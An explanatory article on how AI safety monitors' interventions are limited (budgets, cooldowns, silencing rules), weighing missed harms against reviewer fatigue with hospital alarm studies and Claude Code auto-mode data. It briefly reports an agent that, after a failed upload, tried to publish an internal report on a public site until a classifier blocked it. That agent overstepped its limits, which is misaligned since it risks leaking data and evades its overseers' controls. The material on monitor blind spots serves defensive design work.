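# Limiting how often an AI safety monitor intervenes, and the harms a limit lets through

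## What a safety monitor's interventions are and how they are limited

An AI safety monitor is a system that scores the behaviour of an AI model, an agent or a user for possible harm, either as the behaviour happens or soon after. An agent is a model that uses software tools to run commands, edit files and send messages, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) points out that no developer can yet promise that an agent will always do what it should. It is now common for a second language model to monitor the agent by reading its actions, its written reasoning or both. When a monitor detects trouble, an automated safeguard can act or a person can review the case, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

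A false alarm interrupts useful work, and a long run of false alarms may lead people to stop reading them. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm the people who depend on it or miss critical failures. Designers therefore limit how often a monitor may interrupt people. Any limit strict enough to matter will sometimes block an interruption that would have prevented harm, so designers have to find limits that prevent more harm than they let through.

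### Detection, alert and intervention

Detection is the monitor's scoring of a piece of behaviour. An alert occurs when the score crosses a threshold, whether or not anyone is told. An intervention is a resulting action that affects someone, such as a warning, a block, an approval request, a stop or a call to a human reviewer.

Engineers who monitor servers have long distinguished an alert from the notification sent about it, though everyday usage treats them as the same. In Prometheus' *Alertmanager*, part of a widely used open-source monitoring system, muting an alert stops its notifications, but the alert still exists. AI monitors also produce alerts that interrupt nothing. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the customer can receive an alert for some requests to OpenAI's models while the conversation continues. The documentation cautions that a flag marks actions for review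 and does not establish that the agent disobeyed anyone.

When a monitor is built in stages, the useful place to count alerts is the end of the chain. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers ahead of the human response, starting with probes of the model's internal activations and ending with an automated investigation. If one layer flags something and the next dismisses it, the flag uses computing time but nobody's attention. An auditor who receives a false-positive rate should therefore ask which stage it describes.

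### Interventions from mildest to strongest

In the mildest interventions, the monitor only adds a note to the text the model is working from, and the work continues. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that receives such a note when a web page or file appears to contain planted instructions. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a similar measure in chat, where extra instructions steer the model's answer if a user seems to want spam or malware. These interventions can make the model do its task less well, perhaps by making its answer more guarded, and the user may never notice.

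A warning briefly takes the user's attention and, if it was mistaken, loses some of their goodwill. A block goes further, refusing a single action while the rest of the session continues. Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, so a mistaken block usually delays the task by one retry.

An approval request shifts the burden to the user, because the action waits until a person says yes or no. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests. That figure is equally consistent with careful users overseeing a well-behaved agent and with users who have stopped reading the requests.

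A stop halts the whole task. The user loses the work in progress, or at least the time it takes to find out what happened. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* asks users to compare the monitor's findings with what they wanted before deciding whether to continue, and some ended chats cannot resume. A stop also does not undo anything the agent has already done.

Human reviewers, who judge flagged cases, are the scarcest resource a monitor can call on. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose AI agents take on new clients. When the monitor flags a possible compliance violation, the reviewer has to work out whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as skill at sorting alerts. The strongest measure against users themselves is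 to close their accounts, which Anthropic reserves for severe cases.

The ranking is rough, since ending a two-minute task may well be less of a burden than asking a specialist to look at it. But it shows why a plain count of interventions is a poor measure of their burden, because adding a line to an agent's context and ending its task would each count as one.

### What the error rates measure

Three rates describe how well a monitor separates harmful cases from harmless ones. The running example for these rates is an invented company that runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Without a limit, its monitor flags 9 of the harmful sessions and about 500 of the harmless ones. The numbers are illustrative, and real companies do not know how many of their sessions are harmful.

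Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Some developers report the false-negative rate, the share of harmful cases that the monitor misses, which is 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 500 of 9,990, or about 5%. Precision is the share of alerts that concern real harm, here 9 of 509, or 1.8%.

People new to the subject often find the last figure hard to square with the other two. It follows from the base rate, meaning how common harm is in the first place. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate:

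precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With *b* at one in a thousand, 5% of the harmless sessions is far more than 90% of the harmful ones, so most alerts are false. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 2.0%. For half of its alerts to be real at 90% recall, the monitor could raise only 9 false alarms a day, a false-positive rate of 0.09%. If 1,000 of the 10,000 sessions were harmful, the same monitor would have a precision of 67%. Precision therefore depends on the setting as well as the monitor, and a figure from a test set with many harmful cases does not carry over to ordinary traffic.

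Overall accuracy is misleading here, because the monitor classifies about 95% of sessions correctly, while one that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also warns against relying on accuracy when most actions are benign. It calculates that a false-positive rate of 0.01 would give reviewers 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions.

That calculation counts actions, while the invented company counts sessions. The difference matters because a low false-positive rate per action can still disrupt many sessions. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% on individual actions for Claude Code's complete classifier. If an agent takes 100 harmless actions in a session, and each has an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked by mistake, about a third of such sessions would have at least one block.

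The two kinds of error also have different consequences, so *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of monitors for agents that carry out security tests, reports precision and recall separately. A false negative there is a violation that the agent has carried out. A false positive sends a legitimate action to a human for approval. This does little harm once, but frequent requests are risky because the human can start approving them by reflex.

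All of these rates assume it is settled which cases are harmful. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three language-model "reviewers" with different temperaments label the same 125 agent actions, many chosen to be hard. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. The reviewers' agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simulated reviewers are a weak substitute for people, and ordinary traffic is easier to label than Turan's set. Still, precision and recall depend on who labels the cases, so a small change in either may only reflect a different labeller.

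### Five kinds of limit

Designers have five main ways to reduce the number of interventions a monitor causes:

- An intervention budget is the largest number or rate of interventions allowed for a session, a user, a reviewer or a period.
- A cooldown is a period after an intervention during which the system withholds further ones of the same kind.
- A persistence delay is a rule that a signal must last a set time, or recur, before it causes an intervention.
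- A silencing rule is a standing or temporary instruction that alerts matching a description cause no intervention.
- Grouping of repeats gathers similar alerts into a single intervention.

Server monitoring tools implement all five. Prometheus can cap the number of active alerts under one name, then drop any new ones and count them. By default, it waits four hours before repeating a notification about a continuing problem, according to Robust Perception's training course *Configuring Throttling and Repetition*, and this wait works as a cooldown. In an example from Prometheus' *Alerting rules*, an alert fires only after a service has responded slowly for ten minutes. Engineers can mute alerts that match a description for a set time, or mute a set of alerts while a more general one is active. If a network fault cuts hundreds of servers off from their database, grouping combines the hundreds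 of alerts into one message that lists every affected server.

These tools only partly suit AI monitors. An engineer who learns ten minutes late that a server is down can still repair it, but an agent can delete a database in about a second. The method has a known hazard even in its original use. Grafana's *Inhibition rules*, the manual for a related product, warns that carelessly configured muting rules can silently suppress alerts and make problems harder to detect.

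Grouping is the least restrictive of the five, since every alert still reaches someone, if only as a line in a longer message. The other four produce suppressed alerts, which are alerts whose intervention the limit withheld. Raising the monitor's threshold also reduces interventions, but a session that scores below the threshold produces no alert, so there is nothing to check later. If the company instead keeps its threshold and applies a budget to the alerts, it interrupts no more people than it would with a higher threshold, and it still has a record of the alerts it suppressed.

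Because 500 of the company's 509 alerts are false, a cap on its interventions is nearly a cap on false positives. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes this point about deployed systems in general, and observes that designers therefore choose the operating point based on the false-positive rate their reviewers can handle and accept whatever precision results.

### Three ways to miss a harm

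A missed harm is a preventable harm that nobody stopped. It is undetected if the monitor never raised an alert, or raised one only after the damage was complete. It is suppressed if the monitor raised an alert in time but a limit blocked the intervention. It is ignored if the monitor intervened but the user clicked through the warning, the reviewer approved the action without reading it, or the agent carried on anyway.

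Turan works with two of these categories, dangerous actions that the automatic guard lets pass and dangerous actions that a tired reviewer approves. In Turan's simulation, the combined total is lowest when the guard refers a moderate share of actions to the reviewer, though Turan assumed the reviewer's fatigue and did not measure it in people. Suppressed harms need their own category because the remedy differs. Undetected harms call for a better monitor, ignored harms call for a less burdened or more careful reviewer, and suppressed harms call for a change to the limit, since the monitor had already detected them.

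Suppose the company now sets a budget and spends it on the sessions with the highest scores. A day's traffic then divides as follows.

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, intervention goes ahead | 6 | 50 | 56 |
| Alert, intervention suppressed | 3 | 450 | 453 |
| No alert | 1 | 9,490 | 9,491 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The limit raises precision among the interventions from 1.8% to 10.7%, but 3 of the 453 alerts it suppresses, roughly one in 150, are for harmful sessions. The monitor never flagged one other harmful session.

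The budget does this well only because the scores help distinguish harmful sessions from harmless ones. If the company had kept 56 of its 509 alerts at random, it would have expected to keep one harmful session instead of six. A limit that ignores the score, such as a simple cooldown that withholds whatever comes next, may perform closer to random selection.

A limit of this sort accepts more suppressed harms in the hope of fewer ignored ones. In the example, if a reviewer spends five minutes on each alert, 509 alerts take 42 hours of work a day and 56 take less than five. The company could hire more reviewers, but if it has only one, that person will skim the full list or never finish it. If the reviewer stops all 6 harmful sessions on the short list, the limit prevents more harm only if the same reviewer would have stopped fewer than 6 of the 9 on the full list. If the reviewer's attention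 slips and they stop only 5 of the 6, the limit prevents more harm only if they would have stopped fewer than 5 of the 9. Whether the limit helps therefore depends on how much worse people get at noticing real harms as the number of alerts grows, which can't be determined from the monitor's properties alone.

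## Whether frequent interventions make people miss harms

Alarm fatigue occurs when people who receive many alerts, especially false or repeated ones, respond to them less often or more slowly. Most of the research comes from hospitals, where a bedside monitor sounds an alarm if a patient's heart rhythm, breathing or blood oxygen leaves a set range. These alarms count as interventions because a nurse hears them.

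In 2010 the press reported the death of a patient whose monitor had raised several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes the case and reports a study of alarms in five adult intensive care units with 77 beds. Over 31 days the monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms against stored recordings and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to warrant treatment.

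These figures describe the burden on nurses. Drew and colleagues did not measure whether nurses answered late or missed anything, so the study doesn't show how much harm the burden did. Likewise, an AI company that only counts its false alerts can't tell how much harm they do.

### Overload, desensitisation and distrust

Frequent interventions could weaken people's responses through three mechanisms, and each calls for a different limit.

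Overload occurs when a reviewer receives more alerts than they have the time or attention to sort. The reviewer then gets to a true alert late or only glances at it. True alerts can overload a reviewer as easily as false ones, so the remedy is to send fewer at once, by limiting how many each reviewer receives or by grouping repeated alerts.

Desensitisation means that people respond less to an alert after repeated exposure to it, even if they have time for it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) note in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* that if desensitisation is the problem, the remedy would be to retire old alerts or change how they look. Among the limits, a cooldown is closest to this remedy because it spaces out the exposures.

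People learn to distrust a monitor from its false alarms, and someone it has interrupted fifty times without cause has good reason to doubt the next alert. The remedy for this distrust is higher precision. A designer can reserve the limited alerts for the highest scores, add a persistence delay if false signals tend to be briefer than real ones, or write a silencing rule for a known source of false alarms. A cap that withholds alerts at random relieves overload but doesn't change precision, so it gives people no reason to trust the remaining alerts more.

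Laboratory experiments offer the clearest evidence of distrust in alarms. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) write in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* that people in psychology experiments quickly learn to ignore alarms that are often false, or to respond to them more slowly. Ancker and colleagues describe one possible pattern, called probability matching, in which people act on an alarm about as often as acting is useful.

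Suppose the reviewer at the invented company from the previous section matched probabilities exactly and picked alerts to investigate at random. With 9 real harms among 509 alerts, the reviewer would investigate about 9 alerts a day and stop one harmful session about every six days. Under the budget, 6 of the 56 remaining alerts are real, so the reviewer would investigate about 6 a day and stop about two harmful sessions every three days. The budget would quadruple the number of harms stopped, even though it suppressed a third of the real alerts. This result depends on the reviewer choosing at random. A reviewer who could tell which alerts were real would stop all nine harms without the budget and only six with it.

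Human-factors researchers also distinguish compliance from reliance. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is carrying on when it is silent, assuming nothing is wrong. False alarms chiefly reduce compliance and missed harms chiefly reduce reliance, although the effects overlap. Some experiments that Ancker and colleagues cite suggest that frequent false alarms also worsen people's performance on the task by dividing their attention. A limit on interventions may restore compliance, but it also makes silence weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. At the invented company, the monitor stays silent on one harmful session a day without the limit and on four with it. Users who aren't told about the limit will rely on silence as much as before.

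### How clinicians respond to repeated alerts

Ancker and colleagues tested overload and desensitisation using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians' software showed them about 1.27 million reminders, such as for a vaccine that was due, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The researchers counted false alarms as part of overload, but nobody could review that many alerts by hand, so they used repeated alerts as a proxy for false ones.

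Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeated reminders. These decreases are relative, so one more reminder per visit would correspond to a drop in acceptance from, say, 20% to 14%. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, which suggests that the reminders mattered more than workload.

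Ancker and colleagues did not find desensitisation. They followed six new reminders from their introduction, and acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and late in the season many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule desensitisation out, and the team cites an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

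The 30% figure compares different clinicians and does not follow the same clinician as reminders increase. Sicker patients trigger more reminders, and doctors may also have more good reasons to decline reminders for them. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, nearly twice as many for each extra warning, which does not fit the overload account well. The researchers suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many drugs they take, explains this result. If such a difference can produce this result, it could also explain part of the 30%.

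The evidence on repeats is more convincing because it includes what the same clinician did before. When a reminder reappeared for the same patient, clinicians overrode it 87.9% of the time if they had overridden it the first time, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted it. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, the odds of accepting an interaction warning were 97% lower if the patient had already taken the drug. Doctors in this position have often already made the decision they are being asked for. A cooldown on repeats would avoid asking them again, but it would also have withheld the 12% of previously overridden reminders that clinicians accepted when they reappeared.

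An experiment can avoid some of the problems of comparing different clinicians. Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018), in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, had 30 nurses and nursing assistants look after mannequins in a simulated ward. Half faced 18 alarms and half faced 11, with the same other tasks. Both sets included the same eight alarms that needed action, and the shorter set left out seven that didn't. Participants dealt with 68.9% of the 18 alarms and 86.7% of the 11, and their error rate was 9.5% with the longer set and 2.6% with the shorter. The lower error rate with fewer alarms supports the overload explanation. The response rates are harder to interpret, because participants with 18 alarms could have answered all eight that needed action and skipped only ones that didn't.

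### Whether nurses ignore the wrong alarms

Response times should be a better test, since a late response to a real emergency is a harm. Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and timed how long they took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm. They compared these times with the number of alarms in the previous two hours that had needed no action. In intensive care, the modelled response time rose from 2.8 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms to 8.5 minutes after 80 or more. On an ordinary ward, it rose from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes.

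The sample was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or the patients' condition. A nurse with a restless child and three other patients may hear more false alarms and have less time to answer. Bonafide's team then adjusted for such factors in a larger study, with 38 nurses, 100 patients and 551 hours of film. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that in this study the number of unneeded alarms in the previous two hours no longer affected response time.

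Other factors were associated with how quickly nurses responded to alarms. Nurses took 3.5 minutes when they had one patient and 10.6 when they had more than two. They took 5.5 minutes if the patient's earlier alarms had needed intervention and 10.7 if they had not. This is consistent with a good record building trust, though those patients were presumably also sicker. Nurses responded in 1.2 minutes to alarms that signalled a lethal heart rhythm, compared with 10.4 for other conditions. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms called for action, and the average response to those took under a minute, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* The alarms that nurses ignored therefore seem to have been ones that did not need action.

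A Dutch study of newborns found similar selectivity. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, watched the rooms of ten infants for about 2,400 hours. When the nurse was outside the room, someone came within 90 seconds for only 26% of critical alarms. But the typical low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds, and nurses could see on a handheld device which alarm had sounded. They were more likely to come if the alarm lasted longer, and they came sooner for unstable infants. A low response rate can therefore reflect good judgement, although the study did not establish how often the nurses judged wrongly.

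There is little other evidence on the point. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found just two studies that compared alarm exposure with response time. One was Bonafide's first study. In the other, nurses on an adult ward took 57.6 seconds to reach the patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to reach those with the fewest, but the number of false alarms made no difference. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies and relies largely on nurses' self-reports. In one of the studies, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Such surveys are good evidence that alarms exhaust nurses, but weaker evidence that exhausted nurses miss more emergencies.

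### Why override and approval rates are poor evidence

Many discussions of fatigue start from the share of alerts that people dismiss, because software records it automatically. Doctors have overridden most prescription warnings for decades. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a hospital where they overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts.

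If alert overload made doctors override more alerts, systems that produce more alerts should have higher override rates. A review reprinted in van der Sijs's *Overriding drug safety alerts in CPOE* (computerized physician order entry) found no such relation across published studies. In one study, 14% of orders triggered alerts and doctors overrode 94% of those alerts; in another, the figures were 30% and 55%. According to the review, the lack of a pattern may reflect the small number of studies, which also differed in the kinds of alert they counted.

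Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014), in *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*, compared individual physicians and again found no significant link between the number of alerts they received and their override rates. Alert numbers explained about 3% of the variation. They concluded that alert fatigue did not seem to contribute. But their physicians saw an average of 1.3 alerts a day, which is too few to test what happens at 50 or 500. The study shows that people can dismiss 95% of one kind of alert without being overloaded. Irrelevant warnings could alone explain this, and a budget that cut 1.3 irrelevant alerts a day to one would achieve very little.

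An override may also be correct, and the override rate doesn't distinguish correct overrides from mistaken ones. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. They judged 68.2% appropriate. The rest included overrides involving drug combinations that put patients at risk of dangerously low blood pressure or heart damage.

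The same difficulty affects AI agents that ask permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, slightly above the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier. Neither figure distinguishes careful users from those who have stopped reading the prompts.

Anthropic compares users' responses to permission prompts with their responses to plans. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to say no when they think a decision deserves their attention. However, a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy or misses the point of the task, while most permission prompts concern routine commands with little to object to. The lower rejection rate for permission prompts could therefore reflect either reflexive approval or attentive users who see many bad plans and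 few bad commands. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing which commands were dangerous.

### The test with planted commands

In Anthropic's main experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. They worked in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

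The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The share they stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence so far that people overseeing an AI agent miss more harms as interventions accumulate.

The fall could reflect distrust of the prompts as easily as desensitisation, since a tester had seen dozens of harmless requests by the fiftieth prompt. It could also reflect tiredness after a long session. Overload from many alerts at once is less likely, because an approval prompt holds up the work until someone answers. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Unless the vendor randomly assigned when the command appeared, those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

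It is also uncertain how well the result carries over to ordinary work, so the exact percentages are not a reliable forecast for working engineers. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than an engineer working on a live database, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

The early catch rate may matter more to a designer than the later decline. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If a budget had kept all 1,053 testers at their early level of attention, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, catching 36 of the 910 they approved. Some testers may already have been in the habit of clicking through prompts at work, in which case fewer prompts over many months could help more than this calculation suggests. Within a session, though, fatigue accounts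 for only a small part of what the testers missed, and the larger problem was that a line of text asking for approval rarely made them stop and think.

### Blocks that need no human response

Anthropic ran the same 1,053 commands past the classifier behind auto mode, which blocks risky actions without asking a person. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its block rate did not change with the length of the session. The classifier judges every command by the same procedure, so it does not tire or remember past false alarms. Limiting the number of automatic blocks therefore does not help keep the monitor alert, and can be justified only by the work it saves.

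People added very little to the classifier in this test. They caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it let through, so the two together would have stopped 943, or just under 90%, and missed 110. These figures don't include how many harmless commands each would have stopped.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and presumably their own kinds of task, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

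Automatic blocking still has drawbacks. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a block, and each mistaken block wastes time and computing. A blocked agent will also look for another way to finish its task, and the alternative may be worse. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier stopped it.

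Fatigue can also return when Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, which it does after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The user then has to judge commands in a session that has already gone badly, perhaps after ignoring it for hours. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so human attention is still worth protecting. A user who finds any kind of intervention too annoying can also switch it off or write rules broad enough to avoid it.

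### Diagnosing the problem before setting a limit

A company should first count the interruptions each person receives, because averages can hide what causes most of them. In Bonafide's first study, the median filming session had 75 alarms, but one patient's monitor produced 1,430 in five hours. When a single faulty detector or unusual customer causes most of the interruptions, addressing that source is safer than limiting all interruptions.

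Recipients can often explain what is wrong with an intervention. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. The doctors used "alert fatigue" to describe three different experiences: failing to notice an alert, dismissing it after recognising its title or colour, and reading it carefully but resenting the effort. A log would record the first two as poor responses and might record the third as a good one. Some doctors also found alerts useful even though they had dismissed them within a moment, because the alerts had prompted a thought.

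Interviews can't reveal harms that nobody noticed, so the company also needs planted cases like those Anthropic used, which are harmless but look real to the reviewer. It should place them at random points and vary one condition at a time. Comparing the misses across conditions then helps identify what causes them.

| Pattern in the planted cases | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss more when many alerts are waiting, and recover when the queue is short | Overload | A budget for each reviewer, or grouping of repeats |
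| Reviewers miss more of one kind of alert the more often they have seen it, even if it was usually right | Desensitisation | A cooldown, or a change in how the alert looks |
| Reviewers miss more after a run of false alerts, and fewer after real ones | Distrust | A budget spent on the highest scores, a persistence delay, or a silencing rule for a known false source |
| Reviewers miss most cases from the start, at any volume | Alerts that are unclear, or harms that reviewers can't recognise | Better information, different reviewers or an automatic block |

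The causes can occur together, and real results will be messier than the table. A company would need roughly 100 planted cases early in sessions and another 100 late to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Anthropic's study, from 17% to 5%. It should spread them across many reviewers and weeks. At the invented company, nine planted cases a day would double the number of apparently real harms the reviewer sees, and could by themselves restore some trust in the alerts. Knowing about the test can also change behaviour. Four of the 36 nurses in Bonafide's first study said they had responded faster because of the cameras.

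If the catch rate stays the same as interventions increase, the company has no evidence of fatigue at the volumes it tested. It may still want fewer interventions to save reviewers' time or avoid annoying users, but it should not expect suppressing alerts to help it catch more harms.

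## How many interventions to allow, and at what threshold

A company that decides to limit its monitor's interventions has to set the limit and choose a threshold that keeps interventions within it. The designer first chooses the unit the limit applies to, such as a session or a reviewer's day, and measures how many interventions people can handle well. That capacity determines how many false alarms are acceptable, and the designer then picks the threshold that catches the most harm without exceeding that number. A mistake at any step can leave the company with several times the interventions it planned for, or with a monitor that catches almost nothing.

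### Choosing the unit

A budget can count interventions per action, per session, per user or per reviewer's day, and the right choice depends on who bears the burden. When a mistaken block forces an agent to retry once, it makes sense to count actions. When an alert halts the whole session, a second alert in that session adds little disruption, so the company should count sessions with at least one alert. If people review the alerts, their time is limited, and a limit per session won't protect it because the total number of alerts still grows with traffic.

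A limit on interventions per user guards against false alarms that fall mostly on a few people. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors on an agent that worked with several kinds of software. One monitor had a false-positive rate of 2.7% overall, but both of its false alarms came from the 14 harmless cases that used Slack, a workplace chat program, so the rate there was 14%. Two alarms can't establish a pattern, but a company with thousands of alerts can check whether its false alarms are concentrated among a few users.

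As the earlier Claude Code example showed, false alarms on single actions compound over a session. If a harmless session gives the monitor *n* independent chances to raise a false alarm, each with probability *p*, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a monitor has an independent 5% chance of intervening on each action, its chance of intervening at least once is 23% over five actions, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. To keep that chance at 5% over a ten-action session, the monitor would need a rate of about 0.5% per action.

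But actions in the same session are rarely independent. Gao points out that without an assumption about dependence, the false alarm rate for a ten-action session could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. It stays near 5% if one odd file name sets off every false alarm in a session, and approaches 50% if each false alarm falls in a different session. It is safer to skip the formula, record the highest score in each harmless session, and set the threshold from those scores.

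### Measuring capacity

Capacity is the number of interventions people can handle before they start missing too many harms, which may be well below the number they can get through. The company can measure it with the planted cases from the previous section by raising the volume of interventions in steps and recording the catch rate at each step.

Suppose the invented company finds that its one reviewer works well at 56 alerts a day. It should treat 56 as an average only if the reviewer can cope with busier days. If alerts arrive at random and average 56 a day, about one day in thirty will have more than 70.

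The company now converts its capacity into a false-positive rate. About 50 of the 56 alerts will be false, and 50 of 9,990 harmless sessions is 0.5%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* explains that stating the limit this way lets the designer set the threshold from harmless sessions alone, without knowing how common harm is.

Research often uses much looser limits. The benchmark allows monitors to flag 10% of harmless runs, which would give the invented company about 1,000 false alarms a day. It also cites earlier work in which people could review only 2% of an agent's runs, but even that would be about 200 runs a day. A designer who reads that a monitor catches 95% of attacks should therefore check the false-positive rate at which that was measured.

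### Maximising recall within the limit

Let *t* be the threshold, *R*₁(*t*) the recall at that threshold, *R*₀(*t*) the false-positive rate on the chosen unit, and *α* the limit. The designer's problem is then

maximise *R*₁(*t*) subject to *R*₀(*t*) ≤ *α*

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false alarm rate. For a single monitor, the best threshold is therefore the lowest one that keeps the false alarm rate within the limit *α*. The formula is more useful for choosing between monitors, since the best monitor is the one with the highest recall at *α*.

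Recall counts an alert as a success even if it arrives after the damage. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* replaces it with the probability that the first alert falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harm. The two measures differ widely for attacks in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. One monitor, which read the whole conversation, flagged 96% of these attacks but raised its first alert in that interval in only 17% of them. Another flagged 93% and raised its first alert in the interval in 50%.

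Most of the misplaced alerts came too early, often on preparatory steps. A designer who only wants to prevent harm might accept early alerts, but the reviewer then has less evidence to go on because the agent has not yet done anything harmful.

A limit on false alarms doesn't prevent late alerts, which leave less time to act. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to predict from an agent's steps so far whether its task would fail. They set every monitor's threshold to allow false alarms on about 10% of successful runs. Two older methods caught between 81% and 100% of failures on three of the four benchmarks, but their alerts came just before the run ended. PrefixGuard's alerts came earlier, and it caught 56% to 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. Training it to look further ahead made its alerts earlier still, but sometimes it then caught a smaller share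 of failures. For an agent that might delete a database, the designer should count only the alerts that leave time to act.

### Allowing for reviewers' attention

The formula also assumes that someone acts on every alert. If reviewers miss a larger share of them as the number of alerts grows, the company should instead maximise the number of harms reviewers stop, which is the number of harmful sessions among the alerts multiplied by the share that reviewers act on.

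Suppose the invented company's reviewer acts on 90% of true alerts when the limited monitor raises 56 alerts a day, but on only 40% when the unrestricted monitor raises 509. The limited monitor's daily alerts include 6 true ones, so it stops 5.4 harms a day. The unrestricted monitor's include 9, but it stops only 3.6 harms a day. It would stop more than the limited monitor only if the reviewer acted on more than 60% of its true alerts, since 60% of 9 is 5.4.

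More generally, raising the limit on alerts helps only if reviewers' attention falls by a smaller factor than the number of detected harms rises. Here the limited monitor produces two-thirds as many true alerts, so attention at the higher volume must stay above two-thirds of its original level. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, testers who had answered 50 or more prompts caught less than a third of the share caught early on. A drop that steep would favour the limit, though approving prompts one by one differs from working through a queue of alerts.

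The best budget may lie between the two extremes, so the table adds two intermediate budgets, with attention assumed to fall in a straight line from 90% to 40%.

| Alerts a day | Harmful sessions among them | Share the reviewer acts on | Harms stopped a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 6 | 90% | 5.4 |
| 150 | 7 | 80% | 5.6 |
| 280 | 8 | 65% | 5.2 |
| 509 | 9 | 40% | 3.6 |

With these invented numbers, 150 alerts a day would stop one more harm every five days than 56 would, but reviewing them would take 12.5 hours a day instead of less than five. The curve is fairly flat near the top, so a company doesn't need to find the exact optimum, as long as it avoids allowing so many alerts that the reviewer's attention drops and fewer harms are stopped overall. A second reviewer would change the whole table, because attention presumably depends on how many alerts each person receives.

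### Pricing benefits and costs

Attention can't set the limit for automatic blocks, which nobody has to read. The designer can instead put a value *b* on catching harm and a cost *c* on false alarms, and choose the threshold that maximises

*bR*₁(*t*) − *cR*₀(*t*) − the cost of running the monitor

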